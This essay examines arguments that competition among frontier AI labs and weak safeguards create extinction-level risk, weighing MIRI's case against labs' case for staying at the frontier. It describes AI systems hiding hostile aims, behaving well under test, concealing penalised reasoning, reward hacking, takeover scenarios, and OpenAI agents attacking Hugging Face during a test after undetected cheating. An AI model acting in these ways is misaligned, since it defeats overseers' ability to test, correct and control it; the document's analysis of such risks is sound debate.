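# Commercial competition in frontier AI and the argument that safeguards fall short of extinction-level risk

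## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these companies compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Their critics make two linked claims. The first is that commercial rivalry pushes the companies to build and release powerful models before anyone knows how to make them safe. The second is that the companies' safeguards are far too weak for the models they hope to build next. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. Together, the claims imply that companies left to compete will run an extinction-level risk, meaning a chance that all or nearly all humans die or that humans permanently lose control of the future.

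The critics fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, and the critics mostly do not expect today's models to cause extinction. They worry most about superintelligence arriving through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The dispute centres on the unsolved problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

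### Where the argument comes from

Researchers had debated the danger for years before the heads of leading laboratories signed a public statement about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023. The statement called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement makes no claim about competition or the quality of anyone's safeguards, so a person could sign it and continue building AI, as the three chief executives did.

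The charge about rivalry reached a wide public in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, having spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching the first and largest stage of model training. In a post that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints at length, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed no one else would act responsibly and so they had to reach superintelligence first.

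Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In the post, which CBS News covered in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

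Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger followed up by calling the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This makes their claim hard to test, because a clean record for current models would not refute it, and an accident with one would support it only as a sign of what future systems might do.

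Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a model or a count of past cases. It mainly shows that a well-informed insider sincerely holds the view. Some people doubt even that such insiders are sincere. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock-market listings. This suspicion does not fit Coxon well, since he quit and reportedly gave up shares he had not yet fully earned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies more generally that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly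 bad.

### How a company builds a frontier model, and where safeguards act

Developers build frontier models in a sequence of steps, and different safeguards act at different steps. The following account draws mainly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries.

The company first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Even at this stage, developers can apply a safeguard by removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge, so that the model never learns from them.

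The next stage is pre-training, in which the company runs the data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, and even its makers understand its inner workings poorly. The finished weights are a file that a thief could copy, so security is a safeguard from this point on.

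In post-training, the company makes this raw model useful. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the company rewards good outputs so that similar ones become more likely. Safety training works the same way, for instance by rewarding refusals of dangerous requests. But rewarding the right result can also reinforce a wrong way of producing it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, they seem to have done so partly because they had cheated during training without being caught.

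Developers also test what the model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs, but testing alone does not make it safer. Most leading companies have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks depend on accurate tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so that tests could miss a dangerous ability.

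Deployment means putting the model to use, either inside the company (internal deployment) or by releasing it to customers (external deployment). In external deployment, the company can add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and limit who can use the riskiest abilities. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up much of this control, because it cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily. After release, the company watches for misuse and updates the system.

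Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before any customer has seen it, and outsiders know little about this use. A filter against malicious customers does not help if the danger is the model's own conduct while it writes code for its successor. The relevant safeguards are monitoring of the model's actions, limits on what it can access, and rules about what staff may use it for. Anthropic announced a rule about staff use on November 30, 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, so a safety regime that begins at release would come too late to address it.

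No single safeguard is reliable, so companies stack them, which is called defence-in-depth. The risk that remains with all of them in place is the residual risk. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail for unrelated reasons, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if one ability defeats every layer, three layers may be hardly better than one.

### The six steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

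1. Being first with a more capable model pays.
2. Safety work costs time and money.
3. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.
4. Companies built their present safeguards for present models.
5. Much more capable models may cause irreversible harm.
6. So companies left to compete will take risks that nobody should accept.

The first two steps produce a race dynamic, in which each developer gives up some safety for speed because its rivals might get ahead. In an example from the Financial Express, OpenAI may lose its lead if it decides to spend six more months on safety testing its next model while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. Every company might prefer a slower industry, but none wants to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that a company that does so stands to lose customers, investors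 and the best researchers. It also notes that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger thezvi printed it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is good evidence that the pressure exists, but companies do not always give in to it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 and said that this hurt its competitive position, and in November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The second step of the argument therefore holds in that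 safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, though companies sometimes accept that disadvantage.

The third step depends on what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one more month of testing would cost a company $500 million in lost business and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That month would be worth $10 billion to the world. But the owners of a company worth $300 billion can lose at most $300 billion, so the month is worth only $300 million to them, and they skip it. A monopolist would do the same, because the calculation doesn't depend on having a rival.

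Extinction would also kill the company's own people, which gives them a reason for care that the owners of a polluting factory may lack. But their lives are a minute share of what would be lost, while they would get a large share of the profit and glory. They may also believe, as Coxon reports of his former colleagues at Anthropic, that someone worse will build the AI if they hold back, in which case fear for their own lives gives them a reason to hurry.

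The fourth step is the least controversial when it stands alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi harshly criticizes the companies but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He considers Anthropic's standard the best available, yet calls it "woefully inadequate" for a race to superintelligence. The fifth step gives the reason this gap would matter much more than the usual flaws in a new technology. Engineers mostly learn from accidents, such as bridge collapses, and improve the next design. If a model could permanently take control from humans, they would have no chance to do that.

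The list still lacks a premise between these two steps. Companies built their current safeguards for current models, but they can build new ones for new models, so the critics also need the premise that safeguards will improve more slowly than models do. Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and is not clearly on track to get one, supports this premise but does not prove it. The conclusion also needs a standard for how much risk is too much, because "nobody should accept" is a value judgement that facts about markets and machines cannot establish on their own.

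### Why the two halves are independent

The argument has two parts, either of which could be true while the other is false. The first, about rivalry, is that being first is profitable, safety is expensive, and people outside the companies bear the harm. The second, about safeguards, is that they suit present models, but later models may do irreversible damage.

If the safeguards were strong, competition might be harmless or even useful. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying remains very safe, and Amodei cites commercial aviation as a competitive, complex business that developed a culture of safety. A company that rushed out a model would still be taking a chance, but if safeguards worked at every level of capability, the remaining risk would be small, and the harm from haste would be the ordinary kind that companies can repair.

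*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. That prediction does not mention competitors. On this view, a laboratory with no rivals would have a better opportunity to wait, but going ahead with today's methods would still lead to extinction.

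So evidence for one half of the argument should not count as evidence for the other. Hasty releases do not show that safeguards will fail against a superintelligence, and a filter can break for reasons unrelated to competition. The remedies also differ. An agreement among rivals would relieve the pressure to hurry but would not solve the technical problem, and the extra time would help only if researchers could use it to make progress. This is the reasoning behind pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable so that safety work can keep up.

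Independent claims can still be connected in practice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes gaps in the evidence about safeguards partly to fast development and deployment, which make it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions. If rivalry drives that speed, it also leaves companies knowing less about how well their safeguards work.

### Who holds what

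Critics such as Coxon and the researchers at MIRI accept both halves of the argument and conclude that the world needs drastic measures, which for Coxon may include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei, whose company is one of those the critics accuse, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can worsen the risks. But he maintains there and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of these risks depends on how developers build and govern AI, so careful companies should stay at the frontier and make the others compete on safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think the danger is overstated, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations.

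## The case that present safeguards cannot meet an extinction-level risk

The most uncompromising version of the claim that safeguards are inadequate comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, MIRI's president, used to work on alignment himself but gave up on it after about ten years, according to Kaste's 2025 radio report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. In September 2026, Soares restated MIRI's prediction of extinction for the news site Zeteo. He added that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, is now mainstream among AI researchers.

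MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and forcefully. Soares has also given a figure of 50% within the next decade, according to 24 Chasa's *Експерт по AI спря да спестява за пенсия*, a Bulgarian newspaper story that relays the New York Post. The two estimates need not conflict, since the first applies only if governments fail to act and the second covers only the next decade. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out MIRI's position, support the higher estimate with argument and give no calculation for it.

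### Grown, not designed

The argument starts from the fact that nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. MIRI describes AIs as "grown", not designed. Soares made a similar point at the start of a Harvard talk in March 2026, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). In his example, mad scientists say they are breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them control robots, factories and weapons. He said people might laugh this off, but should worry a little once the scientists start showing progress.

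Developers cannot find a "badness" circuit in an AI system and remove it, because nobody designed the system part by part, and the tenacity that would make it dangerous also lets it finish hard jobs. They can penalise suspicious reasoning when they see it during training, but this may only teach the model to hide it.

A machine can have an aim, in MIRI's sense, without feeling or wanting anything. Stockfish, the top chess program, has an aim because it keeps steering the game towards a win whatever its opponent does, changing tactics as often as it has to. Bensinger and colleagues think that any long and difficult task takes the same kind of persistence, because the world is full of surprises. If so, companies that train models to do long tasks are training them to have aims, whether or not the companies describe it that way.

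Alignment researchers divide the problem of giving AI systems safe aims into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very powerful system pursued it as far as it could, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, because training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, and it produced a taste for sugar and fat that served people well until junk food became available.

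Testing would not reveal the mistake either. A hostile system waiting for its chance would act like a friendly one for as long as it had nothing to gain from hostility. Bensinger and colleagues compare this to judging whether someone would abuse great power from how they play a board game when they know you are watching. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison, which appears in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, is to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials.

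There is a gap here. If nobody can check a model's aims, then its makers would not know if the aims were wrong, but it does not follow that they *are* wrong. Bensinger and colleagues fill the gap by saying that most aims a superintelligence might have would be incompatible with human life, much as most lottery tickets lose. Training does not draw aims out of a hat, though. It pushes hard towards behaviour that people like, and the question is how much of that push reaches the aims underneath. The example of evolution suggests that little does. On the other hand, Bensinger and colleagues concede that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, and breeding, which the razor crabs bring to mind, has a better record than evolution left to itself. People who bred wolves for tameness got dogs. (Admittedly, nobody has yet bred an animal cleverer than the breeder.)

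### Why the first failure would be the last

If the system's aims do come out wrong, people might get in its way, try to change its aims, or switch it off, any of which would make it less likely to reach its goal. A system that is very good at dealing with obstacles would then deal with people as it deals with other obstacles. It would also have a use for nearly everything humans live on, since energy and matter help with almost any goal. It would not need malice to harm people, just as builders do not need to hate crabgrass to clear it from a construction site.

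In considering whether a superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity, Bensinger and colleagues picture it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking a week. They grant that technology would not advance that much faster, because experiments still take time. But they expect such a system to get around this by working with very small machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly. This is the most speculative part of the case, though one can doubt the details and still accept that a large enough lead in technology usually decides a conflict.

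The last step matters most for safeguards. MIRI claims that trial and error, which is how developers get today's models to behave, stops working when a system first has a real opportunity to take over. Everything developers have learned by then comes from systems without that opportunity, so they can't really test a theory about what a system will do with it until a system has it. If the theory is wrong, nobody will be left to correct it, so developers must succeed on what Bensinger and colleagues call the "first critical try".

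Proponents of this argument reject several workarounds. A company could bury a superintelligence in the ground with no connection to anything, but then it would be useless, and companies build these systems to use them. A company could try to deceive the system about its situation, but noticing contradictions is a large part of intelligence. In 2024 Anthropic altered a model so that it treated the Golden Gate Bridge as the answer to every request, and in some cases the model noticed that its replies made no sense and tried to work around the error. Much present safety training relies on human approval, which stops being informative once people cannot follow the plans they are approving.

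### The seat belt and the cliff

Soares told Kaste that he would not call the field "AI safety", because safety is for seat belts. If you were in a car careening towards a cliff edge, he said, you would not suggest a talk about car safety. You would say "let's stop going over the cliff edge". In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), he had already called it silly to talk about seat belts when you are driving towards a cliff, and had found the companies' mitigations wholly inadequate.

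The comparison has force because seat belts work so well. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates that they reduce the risk of fatal injury by 45% for someone in the front seat of a car and by 60% in a light truck, and that they saved 374,276 lives between 1975 and 2017. But a belt does almost nothing when a car goes over a cliff, because it works by holding people in place while the car absorbs the impact, and no car can absorb an impact that large.

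TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that when Anthropic's own researchers raised the alarm in September 2026, the company answered that it was building "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Soares could accept that claim and still argue that the safeguards are too weak to prevent extinction, because the claim only compares them with those of other companies.

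Researchers can estimate how well seat belts work because crashes are common. In 2024, 22,713 people died in passenger vehicles in the United States, nearly half of them unbelted. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for safeguards on a superintelligence, and if MIRI is right, the failures needed to produce one would kill everyone.

The seat-belt comparison is unfair to alignment work. A seat belt limits harm once a crash is under way, and some AI safeguards work like that, such as a monitor that shuts down a misbehaving model. Alignment work is meant to prevent the crash, so it is more like steering. Calling it a seat belt assumes that it will fail. MIRI's reason for expecting failure is its argument about AI aims that nobody can check, and the comparison adds no support to that argument.

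### Residual risk in symbols

The claim becomes easier to argue about as a formula. Let c stand for how capable a model is, p(c) for the chance that it causes extinction if it has no safeguards, and e(c) for the share of that chance which the safeguards remove. Then

residual risk = p(c) × (1 − e(c))

In an ordinary car crash, e for a seat belt is about 0.45, but in the fall it is close to 0. The critics say p rises and e falls as c grows. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured p or e for extinction. Even Coxon thinks present models carry no such risk.

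| Case | p | e | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| More capable model, safeguards as effective as before | 40% | 0.5 | 20% |
| More capable model, safeguards less effective | 40% | 0.1 | 36% |
| More capable model, safeguards good enough to hold the risk level | 40% | 0.875 | 5% |

From the first row to the third, the residual risk grows about sevenfold. The larger p accounts for a factor of 4 and the weaker safeguards for a factor of 1.8. In the second row, the safeguards are as effective as in the first, but the risk still quadruples. Residual risk falls only if the fraction of risk that safeguards miss, 1 − e, shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. The critics therefore claim more than they need to, since the danger could increase even if safeguards improved every year.

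If e describes today's methods applied unchanged to a superintelligence, the companies have largely conceded that those methods would fall short. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques rely on people supervising the AI and "will not scale to superintelligence". The dispute is about the safeguards that companies will have by the time they build such a system, and the critics offer two reasons for expecting e to fall anyway.

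Unlike a seat belt, safeguards against a superintelligence with the wrong aims would face an opponent looking for holes in them. It could try many approaches at once, and only one would have to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards stop any single approach 99% of the time and that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Against one attempt, the safeguards' effectiveness, e, is 0.99. Against a hundred attempts, e falls to 0.99^100, or about 0.37, even though the safeguards themselves are unchanged.

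The other reason is that lessons from present models may not carry over to later ones. Shapira (2026), in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, likens today's safety research to psychoanalysis, since researchers put a model through scenarios and try to work out its personality. He accepts that this is useful for predicting the next couple of generations. But he expects a mature superintelligence to behave as its goals require, whatever the quirks of the network underneath, just as a modern computer program's behavior reveals nothing about the details of how its transistors do logic. If so, knowledge of the quirks will be worthless by then. This seems right about a mature superintelligence but less certain about the generations leading up to it. If each generation resembles the one before it, researchers may be able to update what they know as they go, though Shapira doubts they have time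 to muddle through in this way.

### Is there a cliff?

The seat-belt comparison assumes that there is a cliff ahead, which is the point in dispute. In the formula, a cliff is a level of capability at which p jumps towards 1 and e drops towards 0. If p and e change gradually instead, small failures come first, and they give warning and leave time to stop.

According to Kaste, Soares thinks the cliff is recursive self-improvement, which would turn humans into bystanders and then obstacles. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the idea of a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence as a persistent trope of science fiction. That explains why the idea is familiar, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false. Still, those who assert the cliff have to give evidence for it, and Soares himself is not sure how abrupt the change will be. He told Kaste that one of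 his hopes is that the rise will be gradual enough to frighten people into acting.

MIRI's best argument for a sudden rise in danger does not depend on the speed of progress. Even if capability grew smoothly, the situation could change abruptly when a system first became able to take over. If a hostile system would behave well until then, there would be no small failures to learn from beforehand.

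The claim that there would be no warning holds only if AI systems below the threshold know that they are below it and wait. Clumsier systems might act too early and get caught, which would warn people. Bensinger and colleagues expect some of this. They say that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are bad at it, and they worry that onlookers will conclude from the bungling that the behaviour is harmless. That worry is fair, but they are also conceding that there would be some warning before systems cross the threshold.

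A more modest image may serve the critics better. *Stop AI Now* reports Yoshua Bengio as saying that we are racing into a bank of fog and that there could be a cliff. There may be no cliff, or it may be so near that only a very slow driver could stop in time. Critics who argue this way don't have to prove that the cliff exists, only that nobody can rule it out and that visibility is poor. The case for braking then depends on how large a chance of a cliff is worth taking.

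### Tests with the seat belts removed

Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?*, uses the car comparison against the pessimists. He thinks most of the more alarming AI security incidents are fairly similar to crash tests in which engineers first remove the seat belts, airbags, automatic braking and stability control, and the public then concludes from the results that cars are inherently unsafe.

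A test without safeguards estimates p but does not measure e. Hanania is right to object to reading such a result as a forecast of what customers will face, because that reading leaves out the factor 1 − e. His objection has two limits. First, the attack on Hugging Face, a real company, began in a test. If developers remove safeguards for a test that can reach the outside world, outsiders face p rather than the residual risk until the test ends. Second, how well the full set of safeguards works on this year's models is weak evidence of e at much higher values of c, which is what MIRI's case is about.

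Hanania also observes that the dangers of a major new technology usually appear early. Railways, cars and aeroplanes killed people from the start. By that standard, a technology that was going to kill on a vast scale should already be showing signs of it. But MIRI also predicts few deaths before the threshold, so the lack of such signs so far doesn't show which view is right.

### Could AI make the safeguards better?

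The most hopeful reply is that e may rise with c, because more capable AI can help with safety. Persuasion gives the example of someone using AI to design a deadly virus, where the same AI might rapidly produce a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine. Companies hope that each generation of models will similarly help researchers align the next.

The vaccine example works because people can test whether a vaccine protects. Alignment research done by an AI is harder to judge, since nobody may be able to check that AI's aims. This is why Bensinger and colleagues call plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound. They add that too few human experts can tell a good alignment proposal from a lethal one, which would remain a problem even if AI produced a thousand proposals a day.

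The plan therefore needs a period in which models are good enough to do useful alignment research but too weak, or too closely supervised, to sabotage it. Such a period may exist, because checking work is often easier than doing it, and models might excel at mathematics long before they could deceive a careful laboratory. But it may be too short. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects full superintelligence within two to three years. According to Reed's (2026) summary of his June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once models pass human level. Supervision may also be weakening, since 80,000 Hours reports that behaviour in tests and written logs of reasoning have both become less reliable as checks.

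Irving's position seems about right. MIRI has shown that the plan could fail without anyone noticing, which is a serious defect in a plan of this kind, but it has not shown that the plan will fail.

### When a partial safeguard makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that a partial safeguard can be worse than none. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Since the chalk would only let her fall from higher up, they conclude that it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has the same four premises.

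1. A safety failure is certain to occur. (They count an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. You should not do something if you expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and they ask readers which premise is false. They also say the argument does not apply to hospitals sterilising scalpels, because sterilising scalpels does not make them more dangerous over time.

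Weakening the first premise, on the grounds that nobody can be certain of a disaster, damages the argument less than one might expect. Suppose that without safeguards AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, and no later disaster follows. With safeguards there is a probability q that AI never fails, but if it does fail, it does so later and kills all 8 billion people. Counting only deaths, the safeguards are worth having only if (1 − q) × 8 billion is less than 10,000, which means that q must be above 99.9998%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can come anywhere near that reliability, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Greater precision is also harder to achieve, just as a smaller bullseye is harder to hit, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Using AI to strengthen the defences does not reassure them, because even if defence and danger were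 evenly matched on average, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

The weak point is the phrase "and this ends the matter". An early disaster prevents the later one only if people respond by stopping, or by becoming much more careful. Let s be the chance that they do, and q the chance that safeguards prevent the later disaster. Without safeguards, we expect 10,000 deaths plus (1 − s) × 8 billion. With safeguards, we expect (1 − q) × 8 billion. Since 10,000 is tiny next to 8 billion, partial safeguards do harm if s is greater than q, meaning that the early disaster would have been more likely than the safeguards to prevent the later one. Otherwise they help, even if q is only a few per cent.

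Cappelen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in the case of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, the first attack will be a bigger one, but you should still save the village. They answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later attacks are coming, because a superintelligence might ignore us as we ignore ants, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. (Bensinger and colleagues would say that being ignored would not protect us, since people destroy anthills when they build.) But elsewhere, in reply to those who hope to learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues argue that people and institutions learn too slowly to keep pace with AI. If so, s is small as well, and the early disaster brings very little benefit. It is hard to see how they can use the slowness of human learning against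 the optimists and also rely on people to learn from a lost village.

The third premise is true of only some safeguards. Measures that make a model pleasant and reliable enough to sell do speed up AI progress, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI which seems safe also attracts funding, which speeds it up further. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, makes the same accusation against safety research as a whole. But a stock of antiviral drugs does not speed up AI progress, and Cappelen and colleagues don't object to measures of that sort. In their climbing example, handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher but would also give her something to grab as she fell, so they might be a great idea. A rule that limits how capable the next model may be is also a safety measure, and it restrains progress.

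The remaining warning concerns safeguards that mainly make the next, more capable model acceptable to its buyers and makers. For these safeguards, the argument depends entirely on s, and there is only a little evidence about s. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls and interrupted some of its training, but development continued. That attack killed nobody, so it falls far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths. A disaster that killed thousands might produce a very different response, but anyone who withholds a safeguard in the hope of that response is risking those lives on a guess about politics.

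## The case for careful companies staying at the frontier

Amodei shares much of his critics' fear. He gives AI a 10–25% chance of causing a civilisation-level catastrophe, according to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page Soares and Yudkowsky wrote to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he disagrees with them about whether it matters who builds AI. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, whereas he recalls people talking as if developing AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster.

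If MIRI is right about present methods, a company's care makes almost no difference. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei answers that misalignment is a real risk but is neither inevitable nor "even probable, from first principles". He says the pessimists assume that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a range of humanlike personas in pre-training and that later training selects among them. He grants that a persona could itself be paranoid or power-hungry. His argument falls well short of proving that AI is safe, but the case for careful companies only requires that care make a real difference.

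AI companies give four reasons for careful developers to keep building the most capable models. If they stop, less careful developers will lead. Safety research needs access to such models. A leading company can raise the standards of the others. And during any delay, people will die whom AI-driven medicine might have saved.

### If it is coming anyway

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a message Altman wrote before OpenAI existed. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

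OpenAI turned this argument into a policy in its 2018 Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough.

Anthropic reasons in much the same way. Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage in the company's voice that calls its approach "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In September 2026, Amodei added a geopolitical version, arguing that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

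### A test for taking part

Whether this argument works depends on five quantities that we can at least define. Let r be the extinction-level risk if a reckless developer leads when the first really dangerous systems arrive, and s the risk if a careful one leads. Let a be the chance that a careful developer would lead even without a given company. By taking part, the company raises that chance by q, but it also speeds everyone up, which adds a risk d.

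Risk if the company stays out = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Risk if it takes part = (a + q) × s + (1 − a − q) × r + d

Subtracting one line from the other, a drops out, and taking part lowers the total risk only if

q × (r − s) > d

Suppose r is 20%, s is 15% and q is 0.3. Taking part then cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but a d of 2 points would more than cancel that. If a was 0.2 to begin with, the total risk rises from 19% to 19.5%, even though the company is more careful than its rivals and raises the chance of a careful leader from 20% to 50%.

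| Case (invented figures) | r | s | q | d | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 15% | 0.3 | 2 points | +0.5 points |
| The company barely speeds up the field | 20% | 15% | 0.3 | 0.5 points | −1 point |
| Care makes a large difference | 20% | 5% | 0.3 | 2 points | −2.5 points |
| Care makes almost no difference | 95% | 94% | 0.3 | 2 points | +1.7 points |

The last row is roughly MIRI's view. If r and s are nearly equal, there is almost nothing to gain by winning, which explains why Soares has so little patience with arguments about which company is better.

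The published numbers are of limited help. Hubinger's "above 10%" and Amodei's 10–25% are guesses about the overall risk, which combine r and s and don't show how the risk would change under a different leader. There is a little evidence on q. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a company founded on safety can get to the front, but q also depends on who would be there if Anthropic had never existed. Amodei concedes that d is above zero, since being ahead "accelerates the field", but doesn't estimate it. An informal model on Longterm Wiki compares Anthropic's safety research with its effect on racing. The net impact is listed there as contested, clearly positive in optimistic scenarios and negative in pessimistic ones.

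Amodei's case for slowing down suggests that d could be large. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, losing time must increase it. Suppose an extra year lowers the risk by 4 points. Then the company would cancel the 1.5-point gain in the example by bringing dangerous systems forward by four and a half months.

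The timing of the acceleration also matters. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By that reasoning, any speed Anthropic added in its early years used up time that nobody could have used well, while a month lost now could have gone to useful alignment research. The argument is therefore a better defence of founding the company than of leading the field today.

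### Research on the real thing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason the company exists. It argues that the most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. One such method is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. It also says researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce compelling evidence of the danger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise says, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." It adds that safety has to progress faster relative to capability than it has so far.

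This partly answers Shapira's worry that lessons from today's models will not carry over. They should carry over better when the model researchers study is closer to the model they fear.

Researchers need access to a frontier model, but they don't need to own one, let alone sell one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. So the research did not strictly require a product, though it presumably required funding for chips. Anthropic also argues that research alone is not enough, because an organisation must know how to build the results into real systems quickly.

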